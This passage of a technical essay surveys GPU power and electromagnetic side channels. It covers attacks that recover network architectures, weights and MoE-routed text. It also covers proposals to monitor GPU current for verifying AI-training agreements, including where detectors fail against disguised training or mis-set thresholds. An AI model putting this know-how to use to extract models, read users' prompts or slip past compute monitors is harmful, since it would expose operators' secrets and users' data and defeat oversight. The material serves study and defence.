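This estimate may be too pessimistic about the best current attacks, because its noise level comes from *BarraCUDA*, and *Kraken* needed far fewer traces by combining signals from the same weight. The simulations also did not cover integer weights, which many operators use to save memory. Integer sums avoid this kind of rounding, although the data would still vary less in deeper layers. *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) instead uses electromagnetic measurements to learn which ReLUs are active, then calculates the weights from that.

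### The boundary of physical observation

A sensor fast enough to reconstruct an architecture can be far too slow to recover weights. ModelSpy reduced its radio signal to 10,000 values a second. On the GPU in the earlier example, each value would cover about 500 million multiply-and-add steps. An attacker could recognise a long convolution from such a signal, but could not realistically test a guess about one weight. NVIDIA's own power readings are hundreds of times slower than ModelSpy's signal. To recover weights, *BarraCUDA* needed at least 5 billion measurements a second from a probe beside the chip, along with known inputs and millions of repeated runs.

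No published attack has recovered all the weights of a trained network of realistic depth from a GPU's physical emissions. The deepest network in the simulations had 21 layers, while GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96. At six minutes per weight, recovering even a billion weights would take one graphics card about 11,000 years.

This boundary depends on current methods, and it does not protect weights that an attacker can copy directly, as Zhu and colleagues did.

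## 2026: the same signals used to check what a GPU is doing

The attacks described so far target networks whose owners want to keep them secret. Some researchers now propose using the same signals openly, to check whether a company or government is following rules on AI. A verifier, such as a regulator or another country's inspectors, would use them to find out whether a GPU is training a model, running one or doing something else, without relying only on the operator's word.

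*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) cites a US executive order, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, that required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers an international agreement that would limit the size of training runs but still let data centres run existing models. Inspectors would need evidence that each country was keeping to the limit, but countries would not want to reveal their models or data.

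A power sensor might provide some of that evidence without giving inspectors access to the model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists external sensors among six possible approaches to verification, alongside security features inside the chips, taps on the links between chips, and several ways of learning from staff. Verifiers could add sensors to existing data centres and protect them physically, but Baker and colleagues warn that the approach has unsolved technical problems.

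A verifier has some advantages over an attacker. With the operator's consent, a verifier can clamp a sensor around the power cable and record known workloads on the chip it plans to monitor. It also needs much less detail about what the chip is running. But a verifier might have to watch thousands of GPUs for months without raising too many false alarms, while an attacker may need only one good trace.

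### How training differs from running a model

During inference, when a GPU runs a trained model, data passes forward through the layers. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change, and an optimiser update, which changes the weights. These extra operations were an obstacle for Maia and colleagues, but a verifier can use them as evidence that a GPU is training a model.

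Rahman and Tajdari point out that the backward pass takes about twice the computation of the forward pass. Training therefore uses about three times the energy per token of inference with the same model. A monitor has no count of the tokens processed, however, so a high energy total could equally come from a busy inference server.

The optimiser update is more distinctive because the GPU does a different kind of work. Common optimisers keep two running averages for every weight. According to *NOVAK* (2026), which presents a new optimiser, an efficient update reads four numbers per weight (the weight, its gradient and the two averages) and writes back three. At 32-bit precision, that moves 28 bytes per weight for roughly a dozen operations, so the arithmetic intensity is less than 1 operation per byte.

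Suppose a GPU trains a model with 4 billion weights on eight texts of 512 tokens each. It performs 400 trillion operations a second and moves 4.8 terabytes a second, the memory bandwidth of NVIDIA's H200. One training step then takes about a quarter of a second:

| Phase | Work | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | 33 trillion operations | 82 ms |
| Backward pass | 66 trillion operations | 164 ms |
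| Optimiser update | 112 gigabytes moved | 23 ms |

During the update, the arithmetic units mostly wait for memory, so the GPU draws less current. This causes a short dip in every training step, and inference has no such dip.

### Three kinds of work in a current trace

Gargiulo and Kulp tested whether a probe could detect these differences on one H200. They clamped a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses changes in current, around the GPU's auxiliary power cable and took about 10 million measurements a second. This type of coil cannot measure steady current, so the traces showed how the GPU's current varied but not its average level.

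The researchers recorded 930 traces of five seconds each:

| Class | Workloads | Traces |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 17 open language models, each trained in three ways | 510 |
| Inference | The same 17 models | 170 |
| Non-AI | 25 workloads, such as sorting, copying memory and idling | 250 |

The models had between 4 and 21 billion weights. For each trace, Gargiulo and Kulp calculated 30 summary statistics, most of which describe how the signal divides among frequencies. They gave these to a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. It first classified each trace as AI or non-AI work, then classified the AI work as training or inference.

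The classifier labelled 97 per cent of traces correctly, with an average F1 score of 0.955 across the three classes. Always answering "training" would have been correct for 55 per cent. The researchers tested each AI model's traces with a classifier trained only on traces from other models, so it must have learned something that training runs have in common. This is a stricter test than Energon's, which used the same models for training and testing.

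Almost all of the signal's power lay below 20 kilohertz. Higher frequencies accounted for about 1.5 per cent of it during the optimiser update and less than half a per cent during the other phases and inference. This may be because the GPU's work repeats fairly slowly. In the example above, if the model has 36 blocks, the forward pass spends about 2.3 milliseconds on each, so the pattern repeats about 440 times a second. Even a GPU kernel that lasts a tenth of a millisecond spans 1,000 measurements at the probe's rate of ten million a second. The phases differed most clearly below 200 hertz, in changes that last several milliseconds or more.

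A verifier could therefore use a much slower probe. Gargiulo and Kulp repeated the test after reducing the number of measurements in each trace:

| Measurements per second | Accuracy | Average F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| 9.8 million | 96.6% | 0.955 |
| 610,000 | 96.8% | 0.959 |
| 153,000 | 94.9% | 0.930 |
| 76,000 | 92.1% | 0.901 |
| 38,000 | 94.6% | 0.928 |

Reducing the sampling rate 256-fold lowered accuracy by only two percentage points. The lowest rate is even lower than that of the $3 magnetic sensor Maia and colleagues used. A slower probe would be cheaper and would record less about a customer's model.

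One limit on the 97 per cent result is that Gargiulo and Kulp made sure every training trace contained at least one complete optimiser update. Some real training steps last longer than the five-second recordings. Scher and Thiergart use 6.2 seconds per step for Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model from Meta. At that pace, about 20 per cent of five-second recordings would miss the update. A longer recording would solve this problem.

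The inference traces also covered only prefill, the stage in which a language model reads its prompt, and not decode, in which it generates an answer one token at a time. Prefill is harder to distinguish from training because it closely resembles training's forward pass. But a real server does both. *From Servers to Sites* (2026), a study of data-centre power, describes GPUs that shift rapidly between prefill, lower-power decode and idling, whereas each trace in the H200 experiment recorded a single workload running in a loop.

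### Readings from the chip itself

Rahman and Tajdari reached a similar accuracy without a probe. They used the NVML library to record nine values once a second, including power, temperature, clock speeds, memory use and PCIe traffic. Their data came from 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200.

The classifier, also a random forest, separated training from everything else with 98.2 per cent accuracy using 30 seconds of readings, and 98.15 per cent using five seconds. It wrongly labelled about 3 per cent of the other work as training.

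Readings this slow cannot show individual layers. The classifier instead used changes in the nine values together over several seconds, such as how quickly memory filled at the start and whether power rose and fell regularly. Arithmetic intensity alone would not have been enough to identify training. When Rahman and Tajdari examined 286 other configurations on an H100, mostly inference, 101 had an arithmetic intensity within the range of training.

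The classifier also worked on GPU models left out of its training. When trained on eight models and tested on the ninth, it was at least 99.4 per cent accurate. Many of the same programs ran on several GPUs, so the training data probably included workloads similar to those in the test. Training on a single GPU model was less reliable. Accuracy stayed above 90 per cent when the classifier was trained on one data-centre chip and tested on another, but often fell below 50 per cent when it was trained on a consumer card and tested on a data-centre chip. ModelSpy's layer segmentation had also worked less well across GPU generations, and training on a wider range of hardware might have helped it too.

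The main objection to NVML is that the operator controls the software that reports the values. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) notes that someone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters. Rahman and Tajdari accept this, and their results hold only if the chip protects the readings from tampering, signs them before sending them to the verifier, and runs monitoring software that the operator cannot replace. Current GPUs do not offer verifiers all of these protections.

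How much the objection matters depends on who is checking whom. A cloud company monitoring its customers controls the host computer, so it can trust the readings unless a customer has broken into the system. A government monitoring the cloud company can't trust readings from a computer the company controls. An external probe suits the government better because the government would own it, but inspectors must install it, protect it and probably stay on site. The probe also measures only one quantity, while NVML reports several.

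On one desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared NVML's power readings with those from an ordinary smart plug. During normal workloads, power at the wall rose by 0.97 watts for every one-watt rise in NVML's reading. A verifier with a trusted meter could therefore notice if the reported power did not match the power actually drawn, though this would not confirm the other eight values.

Monfared and colleagues propose a different way to avoid relying on untrusted counters. The verifier sends the GPU a series of computing tasks and times the answers, which arrive later when the GPU is busy with something else. The delay indicates how heavily the GPU is being used, but does not directly measure what kind of work it is doing.

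### Checking work against a declaration

A classifier that recognises training must learn from examples of training that resemble what the operator actually runs. Scher and Thiergart suggest instead giving inspectors temporary access to the operator's code, so that they can record the chips' signals during approved work and later check whether the signals still match. This tests whether the chips are running what the operator declared, so inspectors don't need to identify training itself.

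Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this idea by using a Rogowski coil to measure an H200's supply current about 200,000 times a second. The recordings covered 23.4 hours over several days. The declared work was prefill and decode with one small language model, plus idling. Other recordings contained training or non-AI work.

Kimpson divided the traces into five-second windows and fitted an isolation forest to the declared work only. This method repeatedly splits the data at random until each window is on its own. Unusual windows need fewer splits, so they get higher scores. The monitor flags windows that score above a threshold, which Kimpson set to flag 5 per cent of the windows in separate recordings of declared work.

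The forest was fitted without any examples of training, but it flagged at least 99.9 per cent of training windows in each group of recordings. On a separate test day, it wrongly flagged 0.6 per cent of decode windows and 0.1 per cent of idle ones.

The continuous monitor raised an alarm only when it had flagged three of five successive windows, to avoid reacting to isolated errors. On the test day, it detected all 188 training episodes that Kimpson scored, with a median delay of 3 seconds. The episodes lasted from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

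That false-alarm rate is weak evidence about busy servers, because the GPU was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours, and the one alarm came while it was idle. The test day included less than half an hour of decode and no prefill. With so little data, the true rate during decode could be as high as 6.3 alarms an hour.

Even at the observed rate of one false alarm every 8.8 hours per monitor, inspectors with a separate monitor on each of 10,000 GPUs would receive about 27,000 false alarms a day. They would need a longer test on real workloads, and probably a way to combine evidence from many GPUs, before relying on such a system.

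Unlike a classifier's alarm, the monitor's alarm means only that the GPU did something undeclared, not that it trained a model. Undeclared non-AI work kept the monitor in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time and scored in the same range as training. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to an investigation but does not prove a violation.

### How finely the monitor can distinguish declared work

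Scher and Thiergart leave open how narrowly an agreement should define a workload. They ask, for example, whether the same Llama model would produce a similar signature on 16 GPUs as on 128. Ordinary changes will set off alarms if the definition is too narrow, and undeclared work may fit within it if it is too broad.

In Kimpson's results, the forest trained only on decode and idling flagged every prefill window, even though the GPU was running the same model. Arithmetic limits prefill and memory bandwidth limits decode, so the two stages load the chip differently. The current trace can therefore distinguish two stages of inference, a finer division than training, inference and non-AI work.

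The verifier may not need a separate detector for every stage. After Kimpson added prefill to the forest's training data, the forest flagged only one of 170 prefill windows. It had been trained on those same windows, so the figure may be too favourable. The combined forest also shows only whether the signal resembles any declared workload, not which one is running.

The results depended heavily on which recordings Kimpson used to fit the forest and which to set the threshold:

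| Used to fit the forest | Used to set the threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Decode, prefill, idle | Decode, idle | Detected all 188 training episodes |
| Decode, idle | Decode, idle | Flagged all prefill |
| Decode | Decode | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time |
| Decode | Decode, idle | Missed all 188 training episodes |

The second and third mistakes would be obvious, because the monitor would flag work that the operator has declared. The last mistake is more dangerous. A forest fitted only to decode scored idling as so unusual that the threshold rose above the scores for training. The monitor then raised no alarm, whatever the GPU was doing. Inspectors can catch this error by running some training themselves. In a set of ordinary training windows, the working monitor flagged every one, while the faulty monitor flagged 0.17 per cent. Kimpson adds that inspectors must supervise the original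 recordings closely, and that a test with ordinary training will not reveal every fault.

The margin between declared work and training was also small. Windows of declared work scored between 0.39 and 0.68, and windows of training and non-AI work scored between 0.66 and 0.71, with the threshold at 0.629. The two ranges overlapped only because the first few seconds of each decode run looked unusual.

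The most difficult training run never scored below 0.658. Kimpson estimated that a different sample from the same threshold recordings could have raised the threshold to 0.641, only 0.017 below that minimum. A randomly chosen window from this run would score higher than a randomly chosen decode window 99.4 per cent of the time. This separation is good, but the comparison used only one small model. An operator serving dozens of models would have to declare a much wider range of signals, and training might fall within it.

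Signatures also change from day to day. Kimpson fitted a smaller reference to about four minutes of one decode run, and it flagged 29 per cent of the decode windows from other days, compared with 11 per cent of the rest of the same run. But the main forest, trained on recordings from several days, flagged only the first window of each of five decode runs. Inspectors would therefore need to visit more than once, and again whenever the operator introduced a workload with a new signature.

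Kimpson did not test whether the current could distinguish two language models doing the same task, or two versions of one model. The monitor can separate prefill from decode, but this is weak evidence that it could also separate models, because those stages differ in what limits the chip's speed. Two models of similar design in the same stage would differ much less.

Classifiers also need recordings of every declared workload. Kimpson rebuilt Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier from their published traces, with slightly different features, and applied it to the new recordings. One version labelled all the ordinary training correctly and mistook only 2.4 per cent of prefill for training. Another, which had learned from a wider set of training traces, mistook all of the prefill for training. Neither version's training data included this model's prefill, and a verifier could not have used that data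 to determine which version to trust.

### An easier task than recovering an architecture

The accuracy figures in these studies are similar to ModelSpy's 97.6 per cent for layer segmentation, but the tasks are very different. Choosing among three equally likely classes requires about 1.6 bits of information, while finding the configuration of VGG-16 requires about 42. ModelSpy and DeepTheft worked with thousands of architectures, and a single error in kernel size or channel count made a reconstruction wrong.

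Small errors also add up across the layers of a reconstructed network. But a workload classifier makes one decision per recording, and a longer recording can make that decision more accurate because a training run repeats the same step thousands of times.

Both studies that measured electrical current reduced each five-second window to 25 or 30 summary figures, such as the share of the signal in each frequency band and how often the current dropped. These figures do not locate any layers. The studies therefore show that current can be used to identify what kind of work a GPU is doing, but they provide no evidence that the same method could recover a network's architecture. The raw traces contain more detail, but neither study tried to extract a list of layers from them.

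### From one GPU to a data centre

The two studies that measured electrical current each used a single H200 hosted by the company Amodo Design. Neither tested a second card of the same model, another type of GPU, or a probe that measured several GPUs at once. The NVML results suggest that broad differences between workloads carry over from one chip to another, but those results rely on nine readings rather than one current trace.

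Kimpson's language model was also tiny, with 168 million weights in eight layers. The models in Gargiulo and Kulp's study ranged from about 24 times that size to 21 billion weights, still far fewer than the 405 billion in Llama 3.1 405B. Rahman and Tajdari trained models of up to 70 billion weights, on as many as eight GPUs in one machine.

All three studies included attempts to disguise training. The detectors caught most of them, but one classifier's detection rate fell below half against a disguise that was not in its training data.

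The signature could change in large training runs, where GPUs often divide the optimiser update between them. If 10,000 GPUs equally share the update of a model with 400 billion weights, each handles 40 million weights. At the H200's memory bandwidth, this takes about a quarter of a millisecond, compared with 23 milliseconds in the earlier example. The dip that helped to identify training on one GPU might then be too short to detect with the same features.

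Large runs have another quiet phase, however, when the GPUs exchange their results. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, propose looking for this cycle in the power supply of a whole facility. In their model, the GPUs compute at high power and then communicate at low power, about once a second. The cycle's frequency drifts because every step has to wait for the slowest GPU, so they used a method that tracks a changing frequency. It detected at least 96 per cent of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The meter needed only two measurements a second.

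These results come entirely from simulations, and Kimpson and colleagues chose the strength of the inference signal themselves. Their method detects a regular cycle, so other work that repeats at a similar rate would also trigger it. It searched for cycles that repeat 0.3 to 1.7 times a second. A run with 6.2-second steps would fall outside that range unless it also had a faster cycle within each step.

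Power readings are also better at showing what kind of work a GPU is doing than how much. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), the same researchers explain that the energy needed for one operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage. From measurements on A100 GPUs, they calculated that even with a perfect power trace, undeclared computation equal to 116 per cent of the machine's capacity in the declared number format could go undetected in the worst case. The strictest additional checks they considered, which included re-running the declared work, reduced this to 5.9 per cent.

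## What the same resolution would expose about customers

A monitor that detects training needs to report only a simple label, but the recording used to produce that label contains much more information. In a data centre, the recording may come from a GPU running one company's private model on messages from thousands of people, and inspectors may never have asked any of them for permission. The risk to these customers depends on how often the monitor takes measurements, what data it keeps and who can read that data.

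### What each sampling rate has revealed

| Measurements per second | Signal and hardware | What researchers recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nine readings from the chip, on nine NVIDIA GPU models | Training or other work |
| 7 | Power and temperature readings, A40 | Family of a known model |
| 1,000 | Energy counter, Intel processor | Layers and hyperparameters |
| 10,000 | Radio emissions, consumer graphics cards | Layers and hyperparameters |
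| 38,000 | Supply current, H200 | Training, inference or non-AI work |
| 47,000 | Magnetic field at the power cable, graphics cards | Layers and hyperparameters |
| 200,000 | Supply current, H200 | Reading a prompt, generating an answer or idling |
| 5 billion | Field beside the chip, small Jetson board | Individual weights |

(The figure for radio emissions is the rate after ModelSpy's averaging.)

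The detail recovered depends as much on how long each layer runs as on the sampling rate, so it does not rise steadily with the rate. DeepTheft could reconstruct networks from 1,000 measurements a second because a layer on its CPU ran for about a second. The studies also had different aims, and those on the H200 tried to identify only the type of work.

The overlap in the middle of the table is still awkward for verifiers. Gargiulo and Kulp lost little accuracy when they reduced their H200 recordings to about 38,000 measurements a second. That is nearly four times the rate ModelSpy used to reconstruct layers, and not far below the rate of Maia and colleagues' magnetic sensor. A probe limited to the reduced rate may therefore still record enough to recover a model's structure, though neither H200 study tested this.

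### How many measurements fall in one layer

The inference could fail because an H200 is much faster than a consumer card. By the earlier estimate, a transformer block with a width of 4,096 has 12 × 4,096² weights, or about 201 million, which occupy 403 megabytes at 16-bit precision. To generate one token for one user, the GPU must read all of them, which takes 84 microseconds at 4.8 terabytes a second.

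A probe that samples 38,000 times a second gets about three measurements in that time, roughly one during the attention layer and two during the fully connected layers after it. At 10,000 samples a second, it gets fewer than one.

The same block lasts far longer when the GPU reads a prompt, because it uses each weight for many tokens. Gargiulo and Kulp processed eight texts of 512 tokens at once for most of their models, or 4,096 tokens. At 400 trillion operations a second, the block would then take about 4.1 milliseconds:

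| Measurements per second | Measurements per block, generating one token | Measurements per block, reading 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 0.8 | 41 |
| 38,000 | 3.2 | 157 |
| 200,000 | 17 | 820 |
| 9.8 million | 820 | 40,000 |

With 157 measurements per block, an observer might well distinguish the attention layer from the fully connected layers. ModelSpy had an average of three per layer for ResNet-101, though it made many errors on that network. Normalising the same 4,096 tokens would take only about 14 microseconds, so the probe would probably miss it. Missing it matters less for a transformer than for an image classifier, because transformers nearly always have normalisation in the same places.

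Three measurements per block are too few to show individual layers, but they may be enough to count the blocks, because a probe can detect a regular rhythm if it takes more than two measurements per cycle. In this example, the blocks repeat about 11,900 times a second. A 36-block model would produce about 331 tokens a second, and dividing the block rate by the token rate gives the number of blocks. An observer who knew the chip and the number format could then estimate the model's width from the time each block takes.

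This calculation is idealised. The model's last layer scores every token in its vocabulary. With 100,000 tokens, this would take about as long as two blocks, so the observer would count 38 blocks instead of 36. Real GPU kernels do not reach the full memory bandwidth, and a busy server mixes many requests. The electronics between the power cable and the chip also smooth out fast changes in current. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded only prompt reading, so their data cannot show whether a rhythm near 12 kilohertz remains detectable when a model generates text.

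The type of probe matters too. Their coil responds only to changes faster than about 34 hertz, so a constant level fades from the trace within several milliseconds. Maia and colleagues relied partly on constant levels to recognise layers.

The power-cable and radio experiments that reconstructed layers on GPUs used graphics cards, so their accuracy figures do not apply to an H200. But a direct test is possible because Gargiulo and Kulp have published all 1,610 of their recordings, including 680 in which they disguised training. The 17 language models are public, so their dimensions are available. A researcher could train a recovery model on 16 of them and try to estimate the depth and width of the last. Seventeen is few compared with the 2,820 architectures used for ModelSpy, so a convincing test would also need recordings of many randomly generated transformers.

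### What a competitor could learn

A competitor may not need to recover a model's layers to learn something useful, because one reading a second is enough to show when a company's GPUs are busy, how its load changes through the day, and when a training run starts, stops or restarts after a failure. If the readings show 10,000 GPUs training together for 60 days, and each performs 400 trillion operations a second, the run uses about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The competitor would know roughly how much computation went into the company's next model, possibly months before its release.

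Faster measurements also show how long each training step takes. That time depends on the model's size, how much text the GPU processes in each step, and how the software divides the work. OLMo 13B and Qwen3 14B both took 1.24 seconds per step in some of Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings, although Qwen's batches were twice as large. Step time alone would not identify either model, but combined with the amount of memory in use or a list of likely models, it could narrow the possibilities considerably.

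Monitoring every GPU would expose more than monitoring one, because an observer could compare the traces to see which GPUs work in step, and so infer how the operator has divided a model or a training run between them. Companies put a lot of engineering into that division and may want to keep it secret.

The harm depends on who holds the recordings. A cloud company already knows its customers' working hours because it bills them for GPU time, but the recordings would reveal those hours to a foreign inspector, or to a rival who stole the inspector's files. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) warns that giving data to a third party makes a leak more likely, and that even the fear of leaks could push developers to work faster and take less care over safety, which would defeat one of the main purposes of verification. The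 risk is greater for military work, where the training schedule itself may be secret.

### Text from the choice of experts

Exposing users' data is a separate problem from recovering the architecture. In an ordinary transformer, every token goes through the same multiplications, so the words affect the GPU's current only by changing which bits flip. The trace may reveal the lengths of prompts and answers, but not their content. Some newer designs save work by letting the input determine what the GPU computes, so their traces do depend on the content.

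In a mixture-of-experts model, a small network called a router sends each token to a few of many experts, which are separate groups of weights. *MoEcho* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that the router's choices reveal what people write to a model and what it answers. The study focused mainly on DeepSeek-V2 Lite, which has 64 experts in each of 26 layers and uses six per layer for each token.

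While the model reads a prompt, it groups the tokens by expert, so an attacker can learn only how many tokens each expert received. Ding and colleagues obtained these counts from an NVIDIA RTX A6000's performance counters. They inferred private details with 99.8 per cent accuracy from prompts that followed a fixed medical form. Free text was harder. Even with exact counts taken directly from the software, they identified the right illness from a list of 116 in 56.5 per cent of short prompts, compared with less than 1 per cent by guessing.

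The model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the attacker can learn which experts it used for each. Ding and colleagues timed how quickly the GPU found the memory addresses of different experts, since it finds recently used addresses faster. From these timings, they recovered 82.5 per cent of the tokens in the answers. Many of the errors were close in meaning to the correct word, such as "home" for "house".

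The attacker needs a program on the same machine, access to the same copy of the model in memory, and similar text to train on. Accuracy on general prompts fell from 93.6 to 67.8 per cent when the training text came only from medical questions, even with exact knowledge of the experts. Ordinary users also cannot read the performance counters on a properly configured server.

Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, examined only the last step of such an attack. They assumed the attacker already knew every expert the model chose, then tried to recover the text. The model they studied, gpt-oss-20b, uses four of 32 experts in each of 24 layers. There are 35,960 ways to choose four experts from 32, so one layer's choice can carry up to 15 bits of information. Identifying one token in the model's vocabulary of 201,088 takes at most 17.6 bits.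 They estimate that all 24 layers together carry at most 206 bits per token. The choices could therefore carry more than enough information to identify the token, although much of it repeats from layer to layer.

A simple network that processed each token separately recovered 63.1 per cent of the tokens. A transformer trained on 100 million tokens, which processed 32 tokens together, recovered 91.2 per cent. Replacing some of the experts with random ones reduced accuracy but did not prevent recovery. Nuriyev and Kulp did not test traces with missing layers or a different model. They call power and electromagnetic emissions a plausible way to identify the experts, but did not measure either.

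It would be very difficult to get that information from an external power probe. An expert in DeepSeek-V2 Lite has 8.65 million weights, which an H200 could read in about 3.6 microseconds. All six experts could be read between two measurements of a probe that takes 38,000 a second. A probe that takes ten million a second would get about 36 measurements for each expert, but the experts all have the same dimensions and take the same time to read. To tell them apart, an observer would have to detect the effect of their different weights, which is close to the problem that makes weight extraction so hard.

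The number of tokens per expert would also be hard to see. A prompt of 150 tokens gives each of the 64 experts an average of about 14 tokens. At that size, reading the weights takes longer than the arithmetic, so an expert with 20 tokens takes about as long as one with 10.

Nuriyev and Kulp point out, however, that if the operator puts different experts on different GPUs, an observer may only need to see which GPU is active. A verification scheme with a fast probe on every GPU would collect this information.

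Traffic from other users gives a customer some protection. If 100 tokens pass through a layer of DeepSeek-V2 Lite together, and each is independently routed to six experts chosen uniformly at random, the chance that a particular expert stays idle is about one in 19,000. The observer would see every GPU working, with only small differences in load. A lightly used private server would lack this protection.

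### The shape of a picture

Some models that answer questions about images cut each picture into a number of tiles that depends on its shape. *Shape and Substance* (Hadad, 2026) tested one of them, LLaVA-NeXT, on an Intel desktop processor. The model cut a square picture into four tiles and a portrait one into two, and added a small copy of the whole picture each time. Square pictures took about 111 seconds to process and portrait ones 49. Another program on the computer could tell the shapes apart every time by measuring how long the processor was busy, which required no special permission.

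Hadad also tried to infer what the pictures showed by counting cache misses, the times when the processor failed to find data in its cache. Counting them requires access to the processor's performance counters, which some Linux systems restrict. The test pictures were computer-generated stand-ins for medical reports, chest X-rays, encrypted data and technical drawings. A classifier that used both time and cache misses was right in 84 per cent of cases. The first two types were always portrait and the other two always square, so time alone would have allowed 50 per cent accuracy.

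The evidence that such measurements reveal the content of customers' inputs is weak. Average cache misses varied by only about 6 per cent between types of picture, and the difference disappeared on an AMD processor with a larger cache. An external probe measuring total current would probably not do better.

It could detect the shape, though, because the extra tiles make the GPU work for longer. A data-centre GPU would finish much sooner than Hadad's processor, so one reading a second would probably miss the difference. Thousands of readings a second could show it if the server handled one picture at a time. A picture's shape reveals little by itself, but it might distinguish scanned documents from photographs.

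### A user's age from the power of a whole GPU

Only one of these four studies used power measurements. Fu and colleagues examined models that store part of a conversation in a recurrent state, a fixed-size set of numbers that the model updates with each token. Information from an earlier message can remain in this state after the conversation has moved on and affect how the model processes later text.

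The GPU test used Granite-4.0-H-Tiny, which has both a recurrent state and experts. Each batch contained 15 copies of a known public conversation and one private conversation, and the model was forced to continue all 16 with the same public words. The 15 copies always used the same experts as each other. The GPU ran additional experts only where the private conversation used different ones, so the batch took longer when more of them differed. A drop in the card's power showed when the batch finished.

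Fu and colleagues used the delays to estimate the age of the person who wrote each private conversation. They tested this on 60 synthetic people whose data they had not used for training. Always guessing the median age gave an average error of 11.3 years. The power readings reduced the error to 7.8 years when only the recurrent state differed between conversations, and to 9.6 years in a more realistic test with everything the service had stored.

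The model ran on part of an A100, and the attacker read the whole card's power every 20 milliseconds from an account without administrator rights. If the card updated its reading as slowly as the A100s that Yang and colleagues tested, most of these readings repeated the previous one. Slow updates would not prevent the attack, because the researchers repeated the work until the average delay exceeded a second. In the realistic test, the attacker also needed a service that let them continue another person's conversation without seeing it. The first test required more than five minutes of recording per person.

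An external probe could detect the same delays, even at a low sampling rate. But a verifier who only records the current could not arrange the batches, and on a busy server other requests would change the running time. The danger would come from someone with both the verifier's recordings and an account on the service.

Fu and colleagues also looked for private facts in the power used to read the recurrent state. They measured power 40 million times a second on a reconfigurable chip that ran at 10 megahertz and did one multiplication at a time. By averaging many repetitions, they correctly identified which of four private conditions applied for 47 of 64 people and which of four codewords applied for 48, where guessing would give 16. The same effect would be much harder to see on a GPU, which does thousands of multiplications at once, but the result is a reason not to keep very fast recordings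 unless they are needed.

### Slowing the monitor down

The simplest protection is to measure less often. At 1,000 measurements a second, a probe could no longer follow the blocks of the example model while the model generated text. The phases of training differ most clearly below 200 hertz, so several hundred measurements a second might be enough to detect training. However, Gargiulo and Kulp did not test rates below 38,000 a second.

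Measuring less often does not by itself remove fast signals. If a device measures an 11,900-hertz signal only 10,000 times a second, the signal appears in the recording at a false frequency of 1,900 hertz, and an observer who understands the effect can correct for it. The device must filter out fast changes before it measures. A filter made of ordinary electronic components would be better than one in software, because a customer could inspect it and nobody could switch it off remotely.

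No single cutoff is safe for every workload. A filter that blocks everything above 200 hertz would remove the rhythm of the blocks in the prompt-reading example, which repeat about 243 times a second. If the customer doubled the batch, the rhythm would fall to about 121 hertz and pass through the filter. A monitor would need a lower cutoff for customers who run large batches, and the operator would have to know something about those customers' workloads to set it.

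### Keeping less of the recording

A monitor can also measure quickly but discard most of the data on the spot. A device could calculate Gargiulo and Kulp's 30 summary figures next to the GPU and erase the rest of each five-second recording, which holds about 49 million measurements. It could also run the classifier itself and release only the result. The difference over a day is large:

| What the monitor keeps for each GPU | Items per day | What they could reveal |
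|---|---|---|
| 9.8 million measurements a second | 840 billion | Anything the current carries |
| 38,000 measurements a second | 3.3 billion | Type of work, rhythms, possibly layer structure |
| 30 figures every five seconds | 518,000 | Type of work, length of a training step, perhaps a known model |
| One label every five seconds | 17,280 | Working hours and training schedule |
| One verdict a day | 1 | Whether the GPU broke the rules that day |

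The summary figures are safer than the recording but still pose some risk. One is the rate at which the signal repeats, and 14 describe how its power divides among frequency bands. Together they could identify a model that the observer has recorded before. Gargiulo and Kulp did not test this, but they have published the data needed to do so.

Even a list of labels reveals a customer's schedule, so each verdict should cover as long a period as the rules allow. If an agreement limits the total amount of training, the device could add up training time and report only when the total passes the limit. This fits O'Gara and colleagues' advice that a monitoring mechanism disclose only narrowly specified data, to as few people as possible. They also suggest monitoring only the most powerful AI hardware, which would leave most computers out of the scheme.

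O'Gara and colleagues mainly discuss mechanisms inside the chip, which could block forbidden work and so have less need to report anything. A current probe cannot do that, but it also has no access to the GPU's memory. They warn that the more of a chip's contents a monitor can read, the more likely confidential data is to leak, and by that standard a slow probe is one of the less intrusive options.

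All these limits require the customer to trust the device. In the 1990s the US National Security Agency promoted the Clipper chip, which would have let the government listen to encrypted phone calls once it had established its authority to do so. The chip never came into wide use, partly because people feared for their privacy and doubted its security. O'Gara and colleagues recommend publishing the design of monitoring mechanisms so that developers can check what the mechanisms do. Customers would also need to open some installed devices to confirm that the hardware matches the published design.

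### Who gives permission

O'Gara and colleagues say that any disclosure should ideally have the knowledge and consent of the hardware's owner or operator. In a cloud data centre, others often have more to lose than the owner. The cloud company may accept a probe on its GPUs, but the company renting them has a secret model to protect, and that company's users have private conversations. Fu and colleagues advise cloud operators to treat power measurements from a shared GPU as their tenants' data. On that view, the tenant should also have a say in who receives the recording.

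A customer cannot have complete control over the evidence, however. The customer can decide how inspectors read it but not whether it exists, because someone secretly training a model would withhold the recordings that showed it.

### Why a verifier would keep the raw data

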